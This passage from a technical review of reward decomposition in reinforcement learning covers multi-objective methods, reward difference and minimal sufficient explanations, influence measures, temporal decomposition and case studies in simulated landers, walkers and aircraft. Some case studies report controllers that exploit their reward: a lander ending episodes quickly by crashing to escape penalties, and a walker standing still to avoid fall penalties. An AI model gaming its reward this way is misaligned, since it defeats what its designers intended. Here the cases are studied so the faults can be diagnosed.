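Alegre and colleagues also trained a second network to choose the weights 50 times a second, while leaving the original controller unchanged. Its reward rose as simulated movement became harder for a trained classifier to distinguish from the recordings. Across 80,000 simulated episodes of 30 seconds, the average error in joint angle fell from 10.02 degrees with equal weights to 9.55 degrees with the network's weights. Because the comparison used only equal weights, it does not show whether changing the weights over time helped or whether better fixed weights would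 have done as well.

The chosen weights give some indication of what the classifier rewards. During walking, the second network emphasised the feet, lower body and smoothness. The velocity weight rose briefly at the start of a spin, and two punches coincided with peaks in the tracking weights. However, the pattern changed when the classifier received 2 frames at a time instead of 30, and Alegre and colleagues say it is difficult to draw conclusions from the difference. Several weightings may also produce nearly the same movement, in which case the choice between them is not very informative.

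### Moving through a policy's parameters

The Disney controller changes its behaviour through an input, while its parameters, the numbers inside the network, stay fixed. Xia, Wang and Herrmann (2026), in *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, change the parameters themselves. If training with slightly different weights moves the parameters in some direction, moving them further in that direction may continue the same trade-off without more training. Their algorithm, LLE-MORL, has five stages:

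1. Train a few base policies, each with different weights.
2. Train each base policy a little longer with slightly changed weights, and record the change in its parameters, Δθ.
3. Create new policies by moving different distances along that change, θ + αΔθ.
4. Run the new policies and keep those that no other new policy dominates.
5. Train the survivors briefly, using weights moved by the same proportion, w + αΔw.

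With three components, stage 2 records two directions for each base policy, and stage 3 tries combinations of the two. In general, the number of directions is one less than the number of components. If the algorithm tries ten distances along each direction, a base policy produces 10 candidates with two components, 100 with three and a million with seven. Creating a candidate takes almost no time, but the algorithm has to run each one to measure its returns.

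The hypervolumes below are averages. "Best earlier method" means the best of four earlier methods, which was MORL/D in every row. MORL/D trains separate policies for different weights.

| Task | Training steps | Best earlier method | LLE-MORL without stage 5 | Full LLE-MORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, 2 components | 1 million | 70,500 | 77,400 | 78,200 |
| Hopper, 2 components | 1 million | 375,000 | 476,000 | 487,000 |
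| Ant, 2 components | 1 million | 184,000 | 258,000 | 268,000 |
| Hopper, 3 components | 2 million | 90.1 million | 102.0 million | 106.3 million |
| Ant, 3 components | 2 million | 26.9 million | 33.8 million | 36.1 million |

Most of the result was in place before the final training stage, which added only 1 to 7 per cent. LLE-MORL also did best on all the two-component tasks when the budget was only 150,000 steps. Xia and colleagues also claim an advantage in expected utility on the three-component tasks, but MORL/D is slightly ahead in their own figures, by 382 to 369 on Hopper and 198 to 196 on Ant.

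These results can't be compared with D³PO's, although both papers use Hopper and Ant. On the two-component Hopper, MORL/D has an expected utility of 498 after 1 million steps in this comparison, but 82 after 5 million in the comparison by Ambadkar and colleagues. Such a large difference for the same method suggests that the two teams set up or measured the task differently.

Xia and colleagues call the method interpretable because a direction in a network's parameters corresponds to a change in its returns. Their test on Swimmer shows that this correspondence is local. They trained two policies separately with different reward weights, then briefly retrained the first with the second's weights. Its returns moved close to the second policy's, but its parameters stayed close to their original values. The comparison ignored the order of the neurons, so reordering doesn't explain the difference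 between the two networks. Policies can therefore behave similarly with very different parameters, and a direction that trades speed for energy in one network may not do so in another.

Even within one network, the direction works only over a limited distance. In one of their examples, brief retraining made the policy jump to a separate branch of solutions, and the path between the two policies was no longer continuous. If parameters and returns correspond one to one and vary smoothly around the starting policy, as their error bound assumes, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance for larger steps. The "parameter–performance relationship" they define is a weak condition, since it requires only that the change in returns be some function of the starting parameters and the change made to them, which is true of any network. Their more useful claim is that this function is smooth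 and nearly linear over short distances, and the evidence is the quality of the policies found along the direction.

A direction of this kind describes the returns of a whole policy. It doesn't show which neurons deal with energy use or why the robot took a particular step.

### Learning the components from comparisons

All these methods need reward components that somebody has already written. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from a person's judgements. The person watches two recorded runs and picks the better one, and the software fits a reward that explains the choices. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives each run one score and assumes that a larger difference in scores makes the choice more predictable.

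A single score cannot represent a person who finds one run faster, the other safer, and neither better overall. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat that response as information instead of discarding it. Their model allows four answers: the first run is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each run has a separate score for each of d objectives. If δ is the list of differences between the two runs' scores, the four answers receive these values:

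first better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2

second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2

equally good: α

incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its value. The parameters α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ (not the discount factor here) sets how sensitive the person is to conflict between objectives. With two objectives, α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model gives:

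| Difference in scores | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (3, −3) | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |

The model can still be wrong when an improvement is uneven. With these parameters and a difference of (6, 0.5), "incomparable" has a probability of 63 per cent, although the first run is better on both objectives. Drago and colleagues require the model to be correct only in limiting cases where the differences are all zero or are equally large on every objective. A smaller γ would correct this example.

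Fitting such a model is harder than fitting one score. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements can have a convex training loss for every answer. A convex loss has no local minima where training could get stuck. In the table, "incomparable" has a probability of 94 per cent at (3, −3) and, by symmetry, at (−3, 3). If the loss for that answer were convex, its probability would also have to be at least 94 per cent at the midpoint, (0, 0), where the right answer is "equally good". Their bound on the model's error therefore includes a term that does not vanish with more data.

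The engineer has to tell the algorithm how many objectives there are, and the learned components come without names. The components are also ambiguous, because the formulas use only the sum of the differences and their standard deviation. With three objectives, differences of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and standard deviation, so the model predicts the same answers for both. Rotating every run's scores in this way changes no predictions, so a learned component could be a blend of speed, comfort and safety even if the model predicts the person's answers perfectly. To recover components that a user could recognise, the engineer would need other information, such as separate comparisons for each objective.

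## Explaining one decision by its reward components

If a controller's reward components have names that people recognise, and the controller has learned a value for each, an engineer can use those values to explain a single choice. The explanation compares the action the controller chose with another it could have chosen in the same state.

### Reward difference explanations

Juozapaitis and colleagues call this comparison a **reward difference explanation** (RDX). It has one entry for each component i:

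Δᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) = wᵢQᵢ(s, a₁) − wᵢQᵢ(s, a₂)

A positive entry is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one is a reason to prefer a₂. The entries add up to the margin between the two composite values. (Juozapaitis and colleagues fold the weights into the components, so their formula has no wᵢ.)

Suppose a walking robot's weighted component values are as follows:

| Component | Action 1 | Action 2 | Difference |
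|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| Stability | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Comfort | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Energy | −8 | −3 | −5 |
| Noise | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 19 | 17 | +2 |

Action 1 scores 2 points higher, with 8 points in its favour and 6 against. Comfort adds 5 or 6 points to each total but only 1 point to the difference, so it has little effect on the choice.

Because component values include later rewards, the −5 for energy may mean that action 1 uses a lot of energy immediately, or that it uses little now but leads the robot up a slope, which takes more energy to climb.

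The explanation also depends on which alternative the chosen action is compared with. The lander has four actions, so each choice has three RDXs, one for each action it didn't take. Velocity might be the main reason to fire the main engine instead of doing nothing, while angle might be the main reason to fire it instead of a side engine.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

An RDX becomes hard to read when the reward has many components. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward has more than ten components, including kills, deaths and net worth. They therefore define a shorter version, the **minimal sufficient explanation** (MSX), with a set of positive reasons and a set of negative ones.

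The disadvantage, d, is the total size of the negative entries, here 5 + 1 = 6. The positive set, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive entries whose sum is greater than d. Software can find it by adding the positive entries from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds d. Progress alone gives 4, and adding stability gives 7, so these two form the positive set.

The negative set, MSX⁻, shows why the positive set needs all its members. Removing the smallest member, stability, leaves

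v = 7 − 3 = 4

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative entries whose total size exceeds v. Energy, at 5, is enough by itself. The complete MSX therefore consists of progress and stability for action 1 and energy against it. Progress and stability together outweigh everything against action 1, but progress alone would not outweigh the extra energy.

If several sets of the same size qualify, the rule selects the one with the largest sum. With a disadvantage of 2.5, for example, either progress or stability would be enough on its own, and the rule would select progress. It breaks any remaining ties alphabetically.

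An MSX is no shorter than the RDX when it needs every entry. Suppose the stability difference falls from 3 to 1.9. Action 1 still wins by 0.9 points, but progress and stability now total 5.9, just short of the disadvantage of 6. The positive set must therefore include comfort, which raises its total to 6.9. The negative set must exceed the 5.9 points that remain without comfort, which requires both energy and noise, so the MSX contains all five components. An error of just over one point in the stability estimate could therefore expand the MSX to every component, whereas it would change only one entry of the RDX.

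When action 1 is better on every component, the formula that Juozapaitis and colleagues give puts the largest entry in the positive set. The set's sum must be strictly greater than the disadvantage, which is 0 here, and an empty set also sums to 0. They write that both sets are empty in this case, which would show a user that there is no trade-off. To get that result, a programmer has to handle the case separately.

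The strict inequality can also leave the negative set without a solution. If the entries are +3, +3 and −3, action 1 needs both positive reasons to outweigh the negative one. Removing either positive reason leaves 3, which the negative reason equals but does not exceed. Exact ties like this are unlikely with learned values.

An earlier definition by Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) is stricter, according to Juozapaitis and colleagues, because it assumes the worst possible value for every reason the explanation leaves out. For the robot, progress and stability would have to justify the choice even if comfort, energy and noise all turned out as badly as they can. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the values that the controller predicts, since those determined its choice, and get shorter explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists six works that combine component values,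 sometimes as RDXs or MSXs, with other methods of explanation.

### Influence for continuous actions

A robot joint can apply any torque within a range, so there is no obvious second action to compare with the chosen one. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure a component's **influence**, which is how far it moves the chosen action.

Ideally, one would find the optimal policy for all the components, find another optimal policy without component i, and measure the distance between their actions in state s:

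Iᵢ*(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖

This would require a separate training run for every component. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this by keeping the existing policy's component values. They compare the action that maximises Q, the composite value, with the action that maximises Q₋ᵢ, the same weighted sum without component i.

Searching for the best continuous action is also slow, so they replace each search with one small step uphill from the chosen action, ā. The step is λ∇Q(s, ā), where λ is the step size and the gradient ∇Q shows how fast the value changes as each control changes. Both steps start from ā, so it cancels when one subtracts them:

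Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā)‖

**Fractional influence** is a component's influence divided by the sum of all the components' influences:

Îᵢ(s) = Iᵢ(s) / (I₁(s) + … + Iₘ(s))

The formula for influence simplifies further, although MacGlashan and colleagues do not derive the shorter form. Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by the term wᵢQᵢ, so

Iᵢ(s) = λ|wᵢ| ‖∇Qᵢ(s, ā)‖

A component's influence is therefore the size of its weighted gradient at the chosen action. A component can add 300 points to the composite value and still have no influence if small changes to the action leave those points unchanged. This is why the large but nearly uniform component mentioned earlier, from MacGlashan and colleagues' three-component example, has little influence.

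A component with a low score may still be necessary. A robot standing securely will collect almost the same survival bonus after any small change in torque, so the bonus gets a low score. But in the earlier example of the falling robot, removing the bonus made falling at once the best option. The ideal definition would account for this because it requires finding a new optimal policy without the bonus, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the current action.

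### Why two components can each score one half

Another consequence that MacGlashan and colleagues do not derive concerns controllers with only two components. Suppose the chosen action is an interior maximum of the composite value, that is, a maximum away from the limits of the controls. The gradient of the sum is zero there:

w₁∇Q₁(s, ā) + w₂∇Q₂(s, ā) = 0

The two weighted gradients are equal and opposite, so unless both are zero, each component has a fractional influence of one half, whatever the weights.

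For example, suppose a vehicle chooses a throttle setting, a, between 0 and 1. Each setting has a progress value of 10a and an unweighted energy value of −10a².

| Weight on energy | Best throttle | Progress gradient | Weighted energy gradient | Best throttle without energy | Best throttle without progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +10 | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +10 | −10 | 1 | 0 |

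Doubling the weight on energy halves the throttle, but under the gradient approximation both fractional influences stay at 50 per cent. Comparing the best actions directly would reveal the change. At the lower weight, removing either energy or progress moves the throttle by 0.5. At the higher weight, removing energy moves it by 0.75 and removing progress moves it by 0.25.

With more than two components, the shares can vary, but none can exceed one half at an interior maximum. Each weighted gradient cancels the sum of the others there, so its length cannot exceed the sum of their lengths.

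In a two-component controller, the shares can differ from one half if the action is at a control limit. With an energy weight of 0.4, the best throttle setting would be above the limit. At full throttle the gradients are +10 and −8, which gives progress 56 per cent of the influence and energy 44 per cent. If the policy has not finished learning, its action may also not maximise the weighted sum. In SAC-D, the entropy bonus has its own learned value and the actor is also trained for randomness, so the two reward gradients need not cancel exactly.

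In the three-component illustration, one of the two non-uniform components has high influence and the other has low influence. This is possible because the chosen action is near the maximum but not exactly at it. At the exact maximum, with the third component completely flat, the other two would have equal influence.

Designers can plot fractional influence through an episode to find when the dominant component changes, or average it over many episodes to follow training. MacGlashan and colleagues consider it easier to summarise than an RDX or MSX, and easier to use with continuous actions. However, fractional influence requires a Q-function for each component. It cannot be computed from a PPO critic that estimates only the value of each state, because that critic has no gradient with respect to the action.

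### When each reward is likely to arrive

A component value doesn't show when its rewards will arrive. In Lunar Lander, with γ = 0.99, a crash value of −37 could mean a 37 per cent chance of crashing on the current step or a certain crash 100 steps later. An engineer would probably respond to these two cases very differently.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, separate the timing from the total. For each component i, their method predicts Rₕ,ᵢ(s, a), the average reward from that component h steps after the controller takes action a and then follows its policy. The composite value is

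Q(s, a) = Σₕ γʰ Σᵢ wᵢRₕ,ᵢ(s, a)

These predictions form a table of components by time steps, like the one pictured earlier for a single episode. The discounted sum of each row is that component's value. Subtracting one action's weighted, discounted table from another's gives an RDX broken down by time step. In the walking-robot example, it might show that the energy penalty comes in the first ten steps and the gain in progress only after fifty.

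To learn the table, Ruggeri and colleagues train a separate value function for each horizon. For one component, let Qₕ be the expected discounted reward from the current step through step h. Its training target is

r + γQₕ₋₁(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy under examination would take next. The expected reward at step h then comes from the difference between neighbouring horizons:

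Rₕ = (Qₕ − Qₕ₋₁) / γʰ

This procedure can learn from another controller's experience, including actions that the examined policy would not take. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that, when the values are stored in a table, the procedure converges under much the same conditions as Q-learning.

The explanation can cover only a limited number of future steps. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a 30-step table could omit up to 74 of a possible 100 points of value. It omits much less if most episodes finish within 30 steps.

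The same method can predict events instead of rewards. Each entry is then the probability that an event occurs at that step, and multiplying it by the event's reward gives the expected reward. Ruggeri and colleagues used this version to examine a simulated taxi.

The taxi earns 10 points for picking up a passenger and 20 for the drop-off. It loses 1 point for each movement action and 100 for running out of fuel or attempting an invalid action. Every movement uses one unit of fuel, but traffic stops the taxi from moving 10 per cent of the time. The learned policy changes its plan when the starting fuel falls from 10 units to 9:

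| Starting fuel | Likely refuelling | Likely pickup | Likely drop-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Usually none | Steps 4–5 | Steps 9–11 |
| 9 | Steps 4–12 | Steps 18–23 | Steps 23–29 |

With 10 units, the taxi may still refuel if it meets traffic early, and it might run out near step 10. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer who considers this too risky could adjust the failure penalty until the taxi also refuels when it has 10 units.

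In another state, they compared the policy's choice, driving south, with driving east. Going south leads most often to a pickup at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but it also carries about a 50 per cent chance of running out of fuel at step 6. These outcomes happen in different trips, since a taxi that runs out of fuel at step 6 cannot drop anyone off at step 7. The table gives the probability of each event at each step, but not which events occur together in one trip.

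Driving east leads the taxi to refuel first. Both choices carry a substantial risk of running out of fuel, and the main advantage of driving south is avoiding refuelling and the longer route. A single total for each action would not have shown that the risks were comparable.

Ruggeri and colleagues checked their predicted probabilities against exact calculations for the states the taxi visited in 10,000 episodes. The mean squared errors correspond to typical errors of no more than about 2.4 percentage points. The largest errors reached 28 percentage points for chosen actions and 78 for rejected ones. For the probability of running out of fuel, the largest error on a rejected action averaged 34 percentage points over ten runs. An error of that size would change the expected penalty by 34 points of reward. The method is accurate on average in this small problem, but an individual comparison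 can be badly wrong.

### Predicting a sequence of total rewards

In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) split only the total reward over time, but did so with neural networks on Atari games. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, gives the network N + 1 outputs for each action. The first N predict the next N rewards, and the last predicts the sum of all later rewards.

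They illustrate it with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the discounted rewards are:

| Direction | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone flies down only because the coins arrive sooner. Splitting the reward by component would give 3.52 for coins on the downward route and 3.26 for treasure on the other, but it would not show that the difference comes from timing.

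Towers and colleagues train the outputs using the next state's prediction for one step fewer ahead. For example, the prediction for a reward five steps away moves towards γ times the next state's prediction for a reward four steps away. Ruggeri and colleagues later wrote that one cannot learn such predictions directly from another policy's experience. The training rule used by Towers and colleagues appears to contradict this when each output covers one step, because it needs only a recorded step and the action that the policy would choose next.

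For long tasks, one output can cover several steps. Six outputs can cover the next 30 steps if each covers five, but they show when each reward occurs less precisely than thirty outputs that cover one step each.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing DQN agents on Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman, using the original agents as teachers. The new agents approached their teachers' scores, and changing the number of outputs did not significantly harm performance. Training ran at 248 steps per second instead of 274. However, the predictions describe the retrained agent, which can differ from its teacher even when their scores are similar.

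In one Space Invaders frame, the agent's predictions had clear peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, while later peaks spread over several steps. Rewards in this setting are 0 or 1 at each step, so each predicted reward is also a probability. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent predicted more reward for "fire" than for "do nothing" at first, then less by a matching amount. Towers and colleagues infer that waiting would only delay the reward, because the agent would probably fire soon afterwards. They leave combining this neural-network method with separate reward components to future work.

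### Explaining behaviour under different weightings

All these explanations start from one state and one policy. A designer with several policies, or one weight-conditioned policy, may also want to know how behaviour differs between weightings.

In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) point out that two water-management policies can have similar expected returns but very different risks of disaster. They group policies by returns and behaviour. To represent behaviour, they run each policy 50 times and record the five states with the largest gaps between the highest and lowest Q-values, where a poor action would do the most harm. Their algorithm then offers several groupings, some of which give more priority to similar returns and others to similar behaviour.

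Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, look for the types of movement that produce a policy's trade-off. For each weighting, their method has five steps:

1. Run the weight-conditioned policy for 25 episodes, with 5 per cent random actions, and record the observations, actions and rewards.
2. Cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 time steps and use a neural network to turn each segment into a list of numbers.
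3. Group similar segments into clusters.
4. Train a smaller policy to imitate all the recordings, then train another for each cluster with that cluster's segments removed.
5. Compare the returns of the policies trained on incomplete data with those of the policy trained on all the data.

For component i, let ΔRᵢ be the fraction of the return that the imitator loses when a cluster is missing. With two components, the cluster's attribution score is

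|w₁ΔR₁ − w₂ΔR₂|

The printed formula has ΔR₁ in both terms, but the results show this is a misprint. The score is high when removing a cluster helps one component and hurts the other. It can be close to zero when both components change by similar amounts.

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with rewards for speed and saving energy, gave these results with equal weights:

| Training data | Speed return | Energy-saving return | Change in speed | Change in energy saving | Score |
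|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 | – | – | – |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 | +34% | −15% | 0.488 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 | +24% | −6% | 0.297 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 | −29% | +11% | 0.394 |

Cluster 0 contains small, slow hops, and an imitator trained without them runs faster and saves less energy. Cluster 2 contains longer, faster strides, and removing it has the opposite effect. Rajapakse and colleagues report this effect of cluster 0 in their results, but their discussion reverses it and attributes the robot's speed to cluster 0. The returns and their description of the movements both support the results section.

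The HalfCheetah scores also leave out the weights. Including them would halve every score in this table. Scores for the other two robots, Ant and Swimmer, include the weights and so are not comparable with HalfCheetah's.

The Ant example shows why the score should be read alongside the separate returns. The robot has a separate reward for distance along each of two axes. With equal weights, removing a cluster of fast diagonal movements lowered the two returns by 14 and 13 per cent, but the score was only 0.004. These movements contributed to both returns, so removing them hardly changed the trade-off even though it made the robot worse at both.

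The imitators are a weak point of the method. For Swimmer with weights of 0.25 on speed and 0.75 on saving energy, the imitator trained on all the data earned a speed return of 69.8, compared with 51.3 for the original policy. That 36 per cent gap is larger than the effect of removing any single cluster, which was at most 28 per cent. Rajapakse and colleagues report only one return for each policy, with no measure of how much it varies between training runs. The large and opposite changes for HalfCheetah are more convincing, especially because the recorded movements fit them.

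TREX forms new clusters for every weighting, so cluster 0 under equal weights may not resemble cluster 0 under another weighting. A user has to look at the movements to compare the two. More clusters also require more training. For HalfCheetah, the researchers had to train 15 imitators to explain three weightings.

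## What component values have shown developers and users

Developers have used component values to find out why training went wrong, and researchers have tested whether the same values help people with no background in AI. A developer's simplest check is to compare a component's predicted value with the discounted reward the controller then collected from it. RDXs, MSXs and influence add information about individual choices. Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface that lets a developer step through a recorded episode, select two actions in any state and see how their component values differ.

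### Faults in behaviour

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a simulated two-legged robot has to cross ground with obstacles, and it receives a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. When MacGlashan and colleagues trained controllers for it, the robot often stood still early in training. The controllers received almost no return for forward progress and predicted almost none. The fall penalty influenced their actions more than the forward reward did, but this reversed as they improved.

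An untrained robot that moves at random falls far more often than it walks, so it can learn to avoid falling by standing still before it discovers that walking is rewarded. MacGlashan and colleagues multiplied the fall penalty by a weight that rose from 0.01 to 1 during training. They trained ten controllers this way and ten with a constant weight. Over the first 200,000 updates, the controllers with the rising weight made significantly more forward progress in test episodes. The rising weight may not produce a better final policy, however, because the same algorithm eventually learned a good one without it.

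Anyone who wants to reuse the schedule should check its constants. The printed formula is

w(t) = tanh(β(t − 100))

after the first 100 updates, where t is the number of updates and β is 0.0004. The paper says that the weight came close to 1 after a million updates, but this formula reaches 0.99 after about 6,700. To reach 0.99 at a million, β would have to be about 0.0000026.

MacGlashan and colleagues also plotted influence through a single episode of a trained walker. The forward reward had more influence than the fall penalty except at two points. At one, the walker was about to fall into a pit, and the forward reward had more influence again once the walker regained its balance. At the other, the walker could no longer move forward, and the fall penalty kept it standing. The researchers suggest that more exploration might help if the obstacle can be crossed, but they did not try this.

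Juozapaitis and colleagues examined a more serious failure in Lunar Lander. A controller trained with the own-best rule, in which each head assumes the best next action for its own component, never learned to land. It either flew out of the frame or toppled over and hit the ground. Just before one crash, the RDX showed a higher value for doing nothing than for firing the main engine, because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. They concluded that the controller was ending the episode quickly to escape further penalties, and attributed this to the learning rule. The joint-best and taken-action controllers did land.

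Changing the learning rule made a large difference to performance, but a developer would not have known to change it from the RDX alone. Comparing the learning rules identified the cause. A developer who saw only that the fuel and speed penalties outweighed the crash penalty might have raised the crash penalty and kept the faulty rule.

### Faults in the predictions

Component values have revealed some faults even when the controller was working. In work by MacGlashan and colleagues, a lander landed successfully and its predictions generally matched its returns, but every component's prediction levelled off near the end of each episode. This was correct for most components, but the value of the landing bonus should keep rising as the bonus gets closer. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 100 points is worth 78 points when it is 25 steps away and 99 points when it is one step away.

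The simulator gives the bonus many steps after touchdown. The controller's inputs stay constant during that time, so the network has to make the same prediction on every step. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore added an input that counts the steps since all the lander's velocities fell below 0.001.

To test the new input, they recorded 2,000 flights by an existing policy and trained two value networks on them, one with the extra input and one without. They then compared the two networks' predictions over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings.

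| | Typical error (points) | Correlation with actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 5.61 | 0.521 |
| With the step counter | 1.05 | 0.996 |

Always predicting the average value over those 25 steps would give a typical error of about 6.4 points, only slightly worse than the original network's. The extra input made the predictions much more accurate, but both networks were predicting the returns of the same policy, so the test doesn't show whether the lander would fly better. The controller has little left to decide once the lander is on the ground. A prediction of the total reward would probably have flattened too, since the landing bonus is almost the only reward still to come, but the separate values made it easier to see which reward was responsible.

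Another fault concerned the crash component, which can only be zero or negative. After the controller had learned to land, its predictions for this component drifted to either side of zero. A positive value would mean that the controller expected to be paid for crashing. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the training target at zero,

target = min(0, r + γQ(s′, a′))

and added a training penalty for positive predictions. The predictions then stayed negative and were easier to interpret, but the policy learned no better. The errors had been most obvious when they cut the store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, and they used this smaller store for the comparison.

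Juozapaitis and colleagues found much larger errors of the same kind in the own-best controller. Some heads predicted huge positive values for components that, by the researchers' description, give only penalties. The researchers traced the errors to Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the update size for each network parameter. Early in training, Adam could push a prediction slightly above zero. The algorithm then used that prediction in its next targets, and the error grew.

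Their example is the velocity component. In the standard simulator, this is the change in −100 × speed, so it is positive, not a penalty, whenever the lander slows down. Unless they had changed this term, a positive prediction could have been correct, but a huge one was still wrong because slowing down can earn at most about 100 times the current speed. Their initial learning rate was 0.01, compared with 0.0003 in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiments, and the higher rate may have made the overshoot worse. They did not report a remedy, but capping the targets would be an obvious one to try for the fuel and crash components, whose signs are certain.

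### Reliance on shaping rewards

Both teams found that shaping rewards governed most of the lander's decisions. In one state near the landing pad, the MSX for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing consisted mainly of the velocity and distance components, although Juozapaitis and colleagues had expected the crash penalty to matter most. They saw the same pattern at other decision points.

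MacGlashan and colleagues used a different algorithm and measured each component's influence, averaged over ten training runs. The position, angle and velocity components had a large share of the influence throughout training. The crash penalty's share was large at first but later shrank, and the landing bonus had little influence early on. Several other components never had much influence, and the researchers suggest that these might be unnecessary or need more attention.

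Two methods agree, so the result is fairly convincing for Lunar Lander, but it is less clear that anything was wrong. The controller acts fifty times a second, so if it skips one burn it can usually fire the engine on the next step. The chance of a crash is then almost the same for both actions, and the crash entry in the RDX is small even if avoiding crashes matters a lot. The position component is also the only one that rewards landing on the pad. Neither team reduced the shaping rewards to see whether the landings got better or worse.

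### An aircraft controller at TU Delft

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* (Lemos, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied the joint-best rule to a simulated Cessna Citation 500. The controller must make the aircraft's pitch angle follow a target without making passengers uncomfortable or flying too low. Twenty times a second, it moves the elevator 0.1 degrees in either direction or leaves it in place.

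| Component | Reward on each step |
|---|---|
| Pitch tracking | −(error in degrees)/30, limited to −1 |
| Passenger comfort | −0.3 if the load factor is below 0.7 g or above 1.3 g |
| Altitude | −0.6 below 1,900 metres |

The load factor is the ratio of lift to weight, which is about 1 g in level flight. At 1,915 metres and above, Lemos multiplied all three rewards by 10 because training was otherwise unstable. An uncomfortable step at that height is penalised as much as a pitch error of 9 degrees. Below 1,900 metres, the altitude penalty equals the penalty for a pitch error of 18 degrees. Because of the multiplier, the penalty for any pitch error is also ten times smaller just below 1,915 metres, so a descending aircraft loses fewer points if it pulls up late.

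In one test, the target required a rapid pitch down. After 2.5 seconds the load factor had reached its lower limit of 0.7 g, and the controller left the elevator where it was. The RDXs explained this choice by showing that pitching down faster would have lost more on comfort than it gained on tracking, while easing off would have lost more on tracking than it gained on comfort. Lemos found these differences much easier to read than the component values, which were nearly the same for all three actions.

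In another test, following the target would have taken the aircraft below 1,900 metres. At 18.6 seconds the altitude component already favoured pulling up, but the tracking component outweighed it. By 20.6 seconds the altitude component was large enough to determine the action by itself, and the aircraft began to pull up. It stayed within the comfort limits and above the minimum altitude.

To explain longer stretches of flight, Lemos's thesis also introduces the dominant reward explanation (DRX). It compares the chosen action with each alternative at every step and counts how often each component appears in the positive part of the MSX. During the rapid pitch down, comfort had a slightly higher count than tracking. Once the aircraft had reached its target angle, tracking dominated. The count ignores the size of each difference, so a component that helps decide many trivial choices can score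 higher than one that prevents a single serious mistake.

The explanations also exposed errors in the controller. The aircraft occasionally drifted briefly from its target angle. During one drift, 12 seconds into the first test, the comfort component determined the action even though the load factor was about 1 g, well inside the limits, because the controller had overestimated the effect on comfort. The altitude component sometimes favoured pitching down when the aircraft was far above the minimum altitude, although this rarely changed the action. Lemos proposed more gradual rewards and a stronger learning algorithm but did not test either.

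The decomposed controller and an ordinary DQN finished with about the same average reward over 25 training runs each. The decomposed version took almost three times as long to train because it used a separate network for each component. Sharing hidden layers between the heads, as SAC-D does, would probably shorten training.

The ordinary DQN drifted from its target in a similar way, and Lemos could not tell why without component values. Of these cases, this comes closest to comparing debugging with and without decomposition, but it gives no estimate of the time saved because the same person examined both controllers and repaired neither. MacGlashan and colleagues did not measure debugging time either, and they chose well-tested simulators to illustrate their approach rather than to show large gains. A better test would give developers controllers with known faults, show component values to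 half the developers, and count the training runs each group needs to fix the faults.

The aircraft results also come from a linear model that is accurate only near level flight at 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second, with no wind. Lemos could interpret the controller's choices, but no pilots saw the explanations, so the thesis does not show that a pilot could interpret them.

### Describing an agent and predicting its next action

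Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested component values on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects on each turn. Its six reward components covered damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities.

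The researchers split participants into four groups. One saw reward bars, a chart of the component values for each action. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect each value. A third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. For each of 14 decisions, participants first predicted the agent's action. They then saw what it did and, in the first three groups, an explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of correct concepts.

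The paper gives no effect sizes, but one can estimate them from its F statistics if the groups were about equal in size.

| Comparison of description scores | F | p | Approximate difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both displays against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 | 0.74 |
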